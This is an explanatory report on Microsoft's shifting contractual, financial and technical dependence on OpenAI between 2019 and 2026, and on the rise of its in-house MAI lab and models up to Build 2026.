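# Microsoft's Build 2026 MAI models and its reduced dependence on OpenAI

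## How Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI, 2019 to mid-2025

On 2 June 2026, at Build, its annual developer conference, Microsoft launched seven AI models trained by its own lab, Microsoft AI (MAI). For most of the time since 2019, it had relied on models from OpenAI, the San Francisco lab behind ChatGPT, to run its Copilot assistants. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* called this arrangement a "structural dependency". Microsoft had also invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and it held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until five weeks before the MAI launch.

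### From cloud customer to partner

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2016 OpenAI became a Microsoft customer when it moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The relationship then nearly ended. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that in 2017 Microsoft refused, because of the cost, to supply servers for an OpenAI project to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. Early in 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that run AI models.

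Google's progress changed Scott's mind. In June 2019 he wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had grown "very, very worried" when he saw how far Microsoft lagged in training models. Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself. Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives, and they prevailed.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. Microsoft (2019) announced that it would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new AI technologies, and OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. Neither announcement mentioned control, but according to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the court papers, Microsoft also gained a say over "Major Decisions", including any merger or change of corporate structure. Such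 decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by the money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, which gave it a veto even though it had no seat on the board.

In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a text message from that October in which Altman explained to Musk that Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, while OpenAI stayed free to offer the model to everyone else. The licence kept out rivals such as Amazon and Google but not OpenAI, so Microsoft was always going to compete with its own supplier for customers.

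In March 2021, the companies closed a further deal for up to $2 billion, which they did not disclose until January 2023, when Microsoft committed another $10 billion. Microsoft (2023) described the $10 billion commitment only as "multibillion". It said that Azure would run all of OpenAI's workloads and that Microsoft would put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products.

### One supplier for every Copilot

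In 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, launched GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes code and has run mainly on OpenAI's models ever since. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to Bing, its search engine. A month later it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, which brought OpenAI's models into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Outside developers could rent the same models through the Azure OpenAI Service.

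GeekWire reported that Nadella testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself. Investing in OpenAI therefore meant diverting scarce computing from Microsoft's own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door" and said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer in 1981, and later received most of the profits of the PC business.

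He did negotiate some protection for Microsoft. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the same testimony that the three deals gave Microsoft the licence, OpenAI's "know-how", and the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft's leaders heard 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Over the weekend they set up a subsidiary to employ him and his colleagues, and estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. Altman returned within days, and Microsoft never had to pay. Microsoft's licence already let it use OpenAI's models, but did not secure the people who could make the next ones. To hire them, Microsoft was ready to spend almost twice its whole investment in OpenAI.

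### The AGI clause

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Its licence to Microsoft therefore excluded AGI. In 2019 the only public sign of this limit was OpenAI's statement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Nadella confirmed in his 2026 testimony that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching AGI.

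The contract's definition of AGI stayed private until the trial, when the 36-page 2019 agreement became an exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), in The Verge, quotes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2018 charter uses almost the same words. Willison (2026) objected in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that two companies whose contract depends on the arrival of AGI need a more concrete definition.

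In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that the companies' 2023 agreement added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have reached AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft was by far the largest of these, and its president, Brad Smith, had projected a return of $92 billion in a January 2023 memo to its board. If the report is right, OpenAI could hardly have declared AGI before it was able to pay Microsoft most of the return Microsoft hoped for. At the time of the report, OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029.

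Accounts differ on how the clause would have worked. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* says Microsoft would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, while GeekWire says OpenAI's board would. GeekWire is almost certainly right, since the companies' agreement of October 2025 added a panel of experts to check a declaration made "by OpenAI". It is less clear what Microsoft would have lost. Willison writes that its commercial rights would have become void. GeekWire says it would have lost only future models, which better fits a licence for "pre-AGI" technology. According to the AI news site The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. The 2019 contract cannot settle this, because the later deals changed its terms.

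### How a language model is made, and what it costs

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also limited what Microsoft could train for itself. A few technical ideas make that limit, and much of what MAI did later, easier to understand.

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and customers pay by the token. The numbers inside the function, often hundreds of billions of them, are called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens and, at each step, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. It has absorbed a lot of language and fact, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more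 questions instead of an answer.

Later stages turn the base model into something people can use. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt (for code, by running tests on it), and the program adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Labs use this to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Another method is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is cheap and effective, but a lab that distils a rival's model has not shown that it could have reached the same level alone.

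In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the model into parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number of parameters used for each token. A model with one trillion total parameters and 50 billion active parameters needs about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 50 billion, but the chips must still hold all one trillion in memory.

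A lab trains each model once (after experiments and failed runs), but running the model takes computation every time someone uses it. By a common rule of thumb, the main training run for a model with *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and each token the model later reads or writes takes about 2*N*. With 50 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that is 3 × 10²⁴ operations for training and 10¹¹ for each token served. Once users have put through more than 3*D* tokens, here 30 trillion, running the model has taken more computation than the main training run. The rule omits reinforcement learning and the extra work for long documents, among other things. Still, a company that puts a model into Word and Bing has reason to care about active parameters, because having fewer of them reduces the computation for each token.

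### The limits on Microsoft's own training

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the agreement with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the size of the models it could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's consumer AI work since March 2024, told them, "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation." They describe the cap as a number of calculations per second, which measures a computer's speed. A cap on training would more sensibly count total operations, the 3 × 10²⁴ of the example above. Since that total grows with both the parameters and the training text, a lab under such a cap can make its model larger only by training it on less text. Microsoft could still train small models, and it trained some during this period.

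Neither company published these limits while they applied. The best official evidence is OpenAI's later statement that, under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The end date is less certain. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* cites The Information for it, and Business Insider, in a passage reproduced by Briefly, attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter". Goldman and Kahn give no figure for the cap.

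The contract was only part of the obstacle. According to Nadella, Microsoft had chosen to send its scarce computing power to OpenAI. Lifting the legal restriction would not by itself give Microsoft a trained team or a cluster of chips.

### Four kinds of dependence

"Dependence" has so far covered several different things, and they need not rise or fall together.

*Supply* refers to whose models answer people's requests in Microsoft's products. In mid-2025, these were still overwhelmingly OpenAI's. Supply is the easiest of the four to change, since Microsoft can switch the model behind the Copilot button without the user noticing.

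*Rights* are what Microsoft may legally use, and until when. Its position was strong at the time because it held a licence that no rival had, but the AGI clause weakened its position for the future.

*Ability* here means Microsoft's capacity to train a comparable model itself. Microsoft had OpenAI's know-how and its own people inside the lab, but it had trained no model of that class, and the agreement barred it from trying.

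*Money* is how much Microsoft's revenue and assets depend on OpenAI. Nadella listed three sources of income: OpenAI's payments for Azure, a share of its profits and a return on the equity. Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real gain would come from Azure. The arrangement was typical of partnerships between big cloud companies and AI labs. Staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, examined these partnerships in January 2025 and, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, found that the labs had to spend large sums on their investors' clouds. Part of what Microsoft invested therefore came back to it as sales.

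Microsoft's revenue from the partnership was small relative to its total revenue. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, said in a deposition that the company had recognised about $9.5 billion through the partnership by March 2025, People Matters reported. Microsoft's total revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025 alone. It is unclear how much of Microsoft's Copilot sales the $9.5 billion includes. Microsoft was more exposed through the value of its stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Nadella told the jury the investment had "worked out well because we took the risk".

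OpenAI depended on Microsoft too. In December 2024 it announced that it would abandon the structure that capped its investors' profits, but the 2019 veto meant it needed Microsoft's consent. By mid-2025, according to The Information, Microsoft was withholding that consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI had little time to hold out because a financing round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required the conversion to close by the end of the year.

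## The two new agreements with OpenAI, October 2025 and April 2026

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Microsoft had previously withheld its consent. The two companies also agreed to a new contract, which they amended on 27 April 2026 to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive.

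Neither company has published the new contracts. For each agreement, both companies posted the same short list of terms, first in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025) and then in April 2026 (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026). The table compares those lists with the terms Microsoft (2025) described in January 2025. "Reported" marks details that come only from the press or testimony.

An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model. A right of first refusal gave Microsoft the first chance to supply any new computing capacity OpenAI wanted.

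| Term | Before October 2025 | After 28 October 2025 | After 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2030; reportedly nothing developed after AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Exclusive | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive |
| Research methods | Reported access to OpenAI's "know-how" | Until a panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
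| Where customers can get OpenAI's models | API only on Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Computing for OpenAI | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal | Microsoft is the "primary cloud partner" |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Revenue share, reportedly 20 per cent of Azure sales of OpenAI's models | Revenue share continues | None |
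| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share, reportedly 20 per cent | Until a panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Role of AGI | OpenAI could declare it and so limit Microsoft's rights (reported) | OpenAI declares it, an expert panel verifies it | No effect on the revenue share; otherwise not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Barred (reported) | Allowed, alone or with partners; limits on computing if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |
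| Microsoft's stake | 32.5 per cent, leaving out recent funding rounds | About 27 per cent, valued at about $135 billion | Still a "major shareholder"; no new figure |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A "large" commitment of unpublished size | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |

### What Microsoft got for its consent

Microsoft had wanted the AGI clause removed but settled for a weaker one. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but independent experts would have to agree. Even then, Microsoft would keep its rights to the models, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not define. A verified declaration could, however, end Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and the revenue share.

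The day after the announcement, Nadella told analysts that he did not think AGI as the contract defined it would "be achieved anytime soon", CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported. He also gave an end date that the companies had left out of their list. According to Microsoft's transcript of the call, he said the revenue share and the exclusive rights would last "until AGI or through 2030". If he described the contract correctly, Microsoft's exclusivity would lapse by the end of 2030 even if AGI had not been achieved, two years before the licence expired.

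The October deal treats research IP (intellectual property) separately from OpenAI's other IP. The companies define research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Microsoft keeps its rights to a model's architecture, its weights (parameters), and the code for running and fine-tuning it, none of which count as research IP. So Microsoft can hold, run and adjust a finished OpenAI model until 2032, but its right to learn how OpenAI made the model ends in 2030 at the latest. Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, so after 2030 OpenAI could apparently keep its best model from Microsoft by never releasing it.

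For Microsoft's own lab, the important change was the end of the bar on AGI research. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says the old bar applied to developing AGI with OpenAI's research. Suleyman's complaint about the cap on model size suggests the bar was broader, as does the companies' list, which covers the use of OpenAI's technology in a separate term. Under that term, if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the models must stay below certain computing thresholds. The companies said these thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models, so they would not have constrained Microsoft immediately. Under the published terms, a model trained without any of OpenAI's IP faces no threshold, which gave Microsoft one reason to keep OpenAI's technology out of its models.

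In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could also develop products jointly with other companies, and could release open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) that met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

The financial terms were generous to Microsoft. Its 27 per cent stake, worth $135 billion, implied a value of $500 billion for OpenAI, and Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. OpenAI also agreed to buy an extra $250 billion of Azure services, which was more than the stake was worth. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April 2026 that its commercial backlog, the contracted revenue it had not yet earned, had grown by 99 per cent in a year, or by 26 per cent excluding OpenAI.

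### The conflict over Amazon

OpenAI tested the October terms four months later. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and Azure's main rival.

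Microsoft objected to the arrangement for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), but not to the money or the computing. AWS became the only cloud company besides Microsoft's Azure with a role in Frontier. Customers who bought Frontier from Amazon would get it through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications, while those who bought it directly from OpenAI would get it through Azure.

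On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed. However, the October list had referred to "Azure API exclusivity", while the February statement referred to exclusivity for *stateless* APIs. In a stateless call, the model retains nothing from earlier calls, so the customer's software must resend the relevant context each time. Amazon and OpenAI were planning a "stateful runtime environment" on Bedrock, which would keep an agent's memories, tool connections and user permissions from one step to the next. Analytics Insight's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over Amazon-OpenAI $50B Cloud Deal* identifies this distinction as a core issue in the dispute.

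The distinction may not hold up technically. An agent works by calling a model repeatedly, and a runtime that stores the agent's memories still has to send the relevant ones to the model at each step. If each call counts as stateless, Azure's exclusivity covers it, because the joint statement assigned to Azure any stateless calls resulting from a collaboration with Amazon. Amazon would then be selling a service whose central component ran in a competitor's data centres. If the runtime and the model count as a single stateful product, Amazon could run both. The public wording does not establish which interpretation applies under the contract.

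Microsoft's executives thought Amazon's plan could not work, or could hardly work, without a breach of contract. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering a lawsuit against Amazon and OpenAI, and TechSpot repeated a quotation from an unnamed insider: "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it." Microsoft was milder in public. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who only repeated the February wording on stateless APIs.

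Outlook Business' *Microsoft vs OpenAI* reported that executives believed the deal violated the spirit of the agreement, "if not the letter". This is a weaker claim than the insider's threat implies, since a breach of the letter is much easier to prove than a breach of the spirit. The three companies were already in talks to avoid a lawsuit before Frontier launched. Microsoft never sued, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent firm that analyses the company.

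### Why both sides wanted the April change

OpenAI wanted customers it could not easily reach through Azure. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, describes an internal memo that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's head of revenue, wrote in April. She wrote that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Claw Times, which also cites CNBC. A large company that keeps its data and software on AWS would rather use a model there than send its data to a second cloud. In the same memo, Dresser called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering", according to Windows Central. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a limit on what it owed Microsoft would make its future profits easier to present to investors.

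Microsoft's reasons were less obvious, because it was giving up exclusivity. One was that exclusivity had become hard to enforce. Going to court would have meant suing a company in which it held a stake of about a quarter, and which had promised to buy $250 billion of its cloud services. Even winning might have reduced the value of that stake. The timing was also awkward, because jury selection in Musk's lawsuit against both companies began on the day they announced the amendment.

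Nadella gave investors a different reason on 29 April, saying that Microsoft's customers had changed their expectations about "model diversity". By then Microsoft was selling Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's, which made it harder to insist that OpenAI stay with one cloud. In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and the payments it received no longer depended on AGI.

Within days of the new agreement, Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal* noted that Amazon was adding OpenAI's models to AWS. New OpenAI products must still appear first on Azure, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The companies have not said how long Azure's head start lasts, and a head start of only a day would be worth little.

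### What the licence to 2032 allows

The non-exclusive licence lets Microsoft keep using OpenAI's models in Copilot and its other products until the end of 2032, without paying for the right. Microsoft can also alter the models, because the October terms give it rights to the weights and to the code for fine-tuning them, whereas a customer who rents a model through an API sends requests and receives answers.

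Nadella told investors in April that Microsoft would have "all the IP rights" and that "we fully plan to exploit it". He gave two examples of how Microsoft had already used OpenAI's IP. It had improved Copilot's multi-step searches of a company's emails, documents and meetings. It had also made Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports, faster and more accurate by having the agent adjust its reasoning to the complexity of the request.

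Microsoft's licence has not been exclusive since 27 April 2026, so OpenAI can grant the same rights to others. In principle, Amazon or Google could obtain the weights of OpenAI's models and build them into their own products, as Microsoft does. The April amendment also lets OpenAI sell its models through other clouds, where it can keep the weights under its own control and rent computers to run them. So far, there is public evidence of such sales, but no source reports a second licence as broad as Microsoft's. Some later coverage still wrongly calls Microsoft's licence exclusive.

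Much remains unpublished. The Next Web writes that the amendment removed the AGI clause "entirely", but the companies said only that the revenue share would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". They did not mention the computing thresholds or the research methods, which Microsoft loses under the October terms if a panel verifies AGI, so those terms may well still apply. It is also unclear whether, when the licence ends, Microsoft must stop using the OpenAI models it already has or only stops receiving new ones. OpenAI's filing to go public did not clarify the terms because it was confidential, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported.

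The companies did not mention the $250 billion of Azure purchases in April either, but indirect evidence suggests the commitment survived. Microsoft's backlog of commercial contracts rose from $627 billion at the end of March 2026 to $678 billion at the end of June, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). If the amendment had cancelled most of the $250 billion commitment, Microsoft would have needed extraordinary other sales that quarter to produce this rise.

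In the same annual report, Microsoft told shareholders that its research and product development were "not materially dependent on any single license". This is hard to reconcile with the "massive dependency" that Nadella had described in court two months earlier. But the report's statement covers all of Microsoft's products, most of which existed before OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about Copilot.

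### The revenue share in numbers

Microsoft used to owe OpenAI a reported 20 per cent of Azure sales of OpenAI's models, or $200 million on every $1 billion. Since 27 April it has kept all of this revenue, from which it still has to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. Quartz cites a CNBC source who put the share at 20 per cent. The payments end once their total reaches a cap, which the companies did not publish. In May, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the cap was $38 billion, but could not verify the figure.

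At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap once it had taken in $190 billion. If the count began with the amendment, that is an average of about $41 billion a year until the end of 2030. (If earlier payments count towards the cap, OpenAI will reach it sooner.) Below that average the cap makes no difference. Above it, Microsoft gives up a growing amount:

| OpenAI's revenue, May 2026 to end of 2030 | 20 per cent with no cap | With a $38 billion cap | Given up by Microsoft |
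|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $190 billion | $38 billion | $38 billion | nothing |
| $400 billion | $80 billion | $38 billion | $42 billion |

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to CBS News, and were presumably hoping for something closer to the last row. The total Microsoft has received from the share so far is not public. Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI* quotes a disclosure in which Microsoft combines these receipts with OpenAI's payments for Azure.

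### A lost privilege or a cheaper licence?

The Next Web treated the amendment as a loss for Microsoft. Until April, Azure was the only public cloud that offered OpenAI's most capable models directly, which had brought it business customers when demand for AI rose sharply in 2023 and 2024. Investors seem to have agreed, as Microsoft's shares fell by about 3 per cent on the day, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly. Microsoft's executives described the terms as an improvement. Nadella called OpenAI's technology "royalty free", and Amy Hood, the finance chief, said the predictability of the revenue share was "a real positive for us".

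Microsoft's exclusivity was still worth something in April 2026, but less than before. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider, then had a right of first refusal, and then lost that too. Its remaining exclusivity covered the API. Amazon and OpenAI believed they could get around it, and by Nadella's account it would have expired by the end of 2030. Microsoft therefore lost at most four years and eight months of a right that it might have had to defend in court.

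How much those years were worth depends on how many customers leave Azure for AWS or Google. Microsoft's cloud business as a whole had a gross margin of 66 per cent in the quarter before the amendment. If Azure sales of OpenAI's models earned the same margin before the revenue share, Microsoft kept 46 cents of each dollar of sales after paying OpenAI 20 cents, and it now keeps 66. By this rough calculation, it could lose about 30 per cent of those sales and still make the same gross profit. AI services probably have thinner margins than the rest of the cloud business, which makes the saving matter more. At a margin of 50 per cent, Microsoft could lose 40 per cent of the sales.

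This leaves out two opposing effects. A customer that moves to AWS for OpenAI's models may take its databases and storage along, and losing that business would cost Microsoft far more than losing the model sales. But Microsoft may also collect a share of what OpenAI earns on AWS. In their February statement, the companies said that the revenue share had "always included" OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If the amendment kept that rule, Microsoft would still earn some money when a customer moves from Azure to AWS, until OpenAI reaches the cap.

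The claim that Microsoft also removed an uncertainty is weaker. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the revenue share, and now it cannot. But Nadella had told investors six months earlier that he did not expect AGI, as the contract defined it, any time soon, so by his estimate the risk was small. To remove it, Microsoft accepted a cap. The cap costs Microsoft most if OpenAI does extremely well, and AGI would be the most extreme case. The new terms protect Microsoft better if a panel verifies AGI early, before OpenAI has paid much, but Microsoft would have earned more under the old terms if OpenAI grows fast and nobody declares AGI.

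On balance, the deal looks reasonable for Microsoft, and better than the fall in its share price suggested. Microsoft gave up a right that was expiring and in dispute, and saved money immediately. The main risk is that OpenAI's models had been drawing customers to the rest of Azure, and no published figure shows how many of them would otherwise have chosen another cloud.

However, the amendment did little to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and instead made it cheaper. Hood told investors that the IP Microsoft gets from its partnerships is "obviously free to us for a long time", and that using it improves the company's margins. The amendment removed the licence fee on OpenAI's technology until the end of 2032, so until then a model from Microsoft's own lab is worth using in Copilot only if it costs less to run than OpenAI's models or does the job better.

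## Microsoft builds its own lab, March 2024 to May 2026

Microsoft's licence gave it OpenAI's finished models, but it needed its own researchers to train comparable ones. The core of its research team arrived in March 2024, nineteen months before OpenAI agreed to let Microsoft pursue AGI alone.

### The team from Inflection

On 19 March 2024 Nadella announced MAI, a new division led by Suleyman. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, and then Inflection AI, a start-up with its own language model and a chatbot called Pi. Karén Simonyan, Inflection's chief scientist, became chief scientist at MAI. He had helped lead the development of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder* that Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's other staff. According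 to The Information, Microsoft paid $650 million for the rights to Inflection's intellectual property.

MAI's first job was to improve products. Nadella gave Suleyman the teams behind Copilot, Bing and the Edge browser, along with a group working on generative AI (Nadella, 2024, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*). Kevin Scott stayed in charge of the company's overall AI strategy, and Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's "most strategic and important partnership".

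Still, the new staff knew how to train a language model. Constellation Research's *Microsoft names Suleyman head of consumer AI, Microsoft AI* notes that Inflection had built the Inflection 2.5 model and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip for AI training. Microsoft had co-led Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round the year before.

### The model that did not appear

In May 2024 The Information reported that Suleyman was overseeing a new model, known internally as MAI-1. It would have about 500 billion parameters, compared with more than a trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 70 billion for the smaller open models from Meta and the French lab Mistral. Two Microsoft employees said it was separate from Inflection's models, though it might use the start-up's training data.

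The training data also included text written by GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft allegedly developing MAI-1, a competing model to OpenAI's GPT-4* (2024). Training on that text would be a form of distillation, so even a successful MAI-1 would have gotten some of its ability from OpenAI's model. Scott played the project down on LinkedIn, writing "I'm not sure why this is news" and pointing out that Microsoft's researchers had long built their own models, such as the small Phi series.

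Microsoft had considered showing MAI-1 at Build that same month, but released no model under that name until August 2025. The cap on its training may be one reason for the delay. If MAI-1 was a dense model, training it on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a very large run for 2024. Neither company has said whether the cap allowed that much.

Suleyman says that in early 2025, well after the MAI-1 report, Microsoft decided to compete with the most capable models. In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he said this decision shaped the contract talks that ended in October 2025. He was less consistent about the cause, saying that OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 had triggered the change but also that Microsoft had been moving in this direction "way before" then.

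### The first released models, August to October 2025

On 28 August 2025 MAI released a speech model, MAI-Voice-1, and opened a text model, MAI-1-preview, to public testing. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* describes MAI-1-preview as the lab's first foundation model "trained end-to-end", meaning that MAI carried out every stage of the training itself. MAI trained the model, a mixture of experts, on about 15,000 H100s. The announcement gives no parameter count and does not mention the 500-billion-parameter project of the year before.

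The public tested it on LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and only the differences between scores matter. A model that leads another by *d* points should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64 per cent for a 100-point lead.

Çelebi (2025) reported in *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* that MAI-1-preview entered in 13th place. According to CIO Insider, the models above it included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI. GPT-5 was three weeks old, but R1 and Grok 3 had first appeared early in the year. On this test, MAI was at least half a year behind several competitors, including DeepSeek, which had access to far fewer advanced chips than Microsoft did.

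*Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) relayed Microsoft's claim that both new models performed at the level of the world's best. The ranking contradicts this for MAI-1-preview. Suleyman said the model was "punching way above its weight" and credited careful selection of training data, which avoids using computation on text that teaches the model little. For comparison, Albergotti noted that xAI had used more than 100,000 H100s for Grok. Suleyman may well be right, but chip counts alone can't confirm it because total computation also depends on training time, which Microsoft did not publish. A cluster of 15,000 chips running for seven months does about as much work as 105,000 of the same chips running for one.

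The speech model, MAI-Voice-1, was better evidence of the lab's value than MAI-1-preview. It could generate a minute of audio in less than a second on a single chip, and Copilot Daily already used it to read the news. Microsoft planned to use MAI-1-preview only for "certain text use cases" in Copilot over the following weeks.

MAI's first image generator, MAI-Image-1, followed on 13 October. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that it entered LMArena's image ranking in ninth place, with a preliminary score of 1096. Microsoft AI (2025) later added it to Bing Image Creator, where users could choose it instead of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 or GPT-4o. The lab was therefore closer to its competitors in speech and images than in text, but most of Copilot's work is in text.

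### A team for superintelligence

At a staff meeting on 11 September 2025, Suleyman said a company of Microsoft's size had to be able to be "self-sufficient in AI, if we choose to". PCMag's *Microsoft Wants to Be ‘Self-Sufficient’ In AI, Plans to Expand Computing Power* took the quotation from a transcript leaked to Business Insider. The words "if we choose to" describe an option to do without OpenAI, not a plan to leave it.

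The October agreement removed the legal obstacle, and nine days later, on 6 November, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. He would lead it, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Other senior MAI researchers would also move to the new work, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). Goldman and Kahn reported that the team also included people Microsoft had hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

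In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance. He worries that people would have to keep containing and aligning a superintelligence able to keep improving itself, for as long as it existed. He uses "containing" to mean securing and controlling it, and "aligning" to mean making it care enough about people not to harm them. He writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how this could be guaranteed.

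He proposes building narrower systems, which he calls "humanist superintelligence". They would work on particular problems, mostly within one field, with real limits on how far they can act alone. He expects them to be easier to contain, and names three uses: personal AI companions, medical diagnosis and the search for cheap clean energy. His main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed 85 per cent of the difficult cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 20 per cent for doctors. But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that coordinates the work of language models, so its score is weak evidence that MAI could train a leading model.

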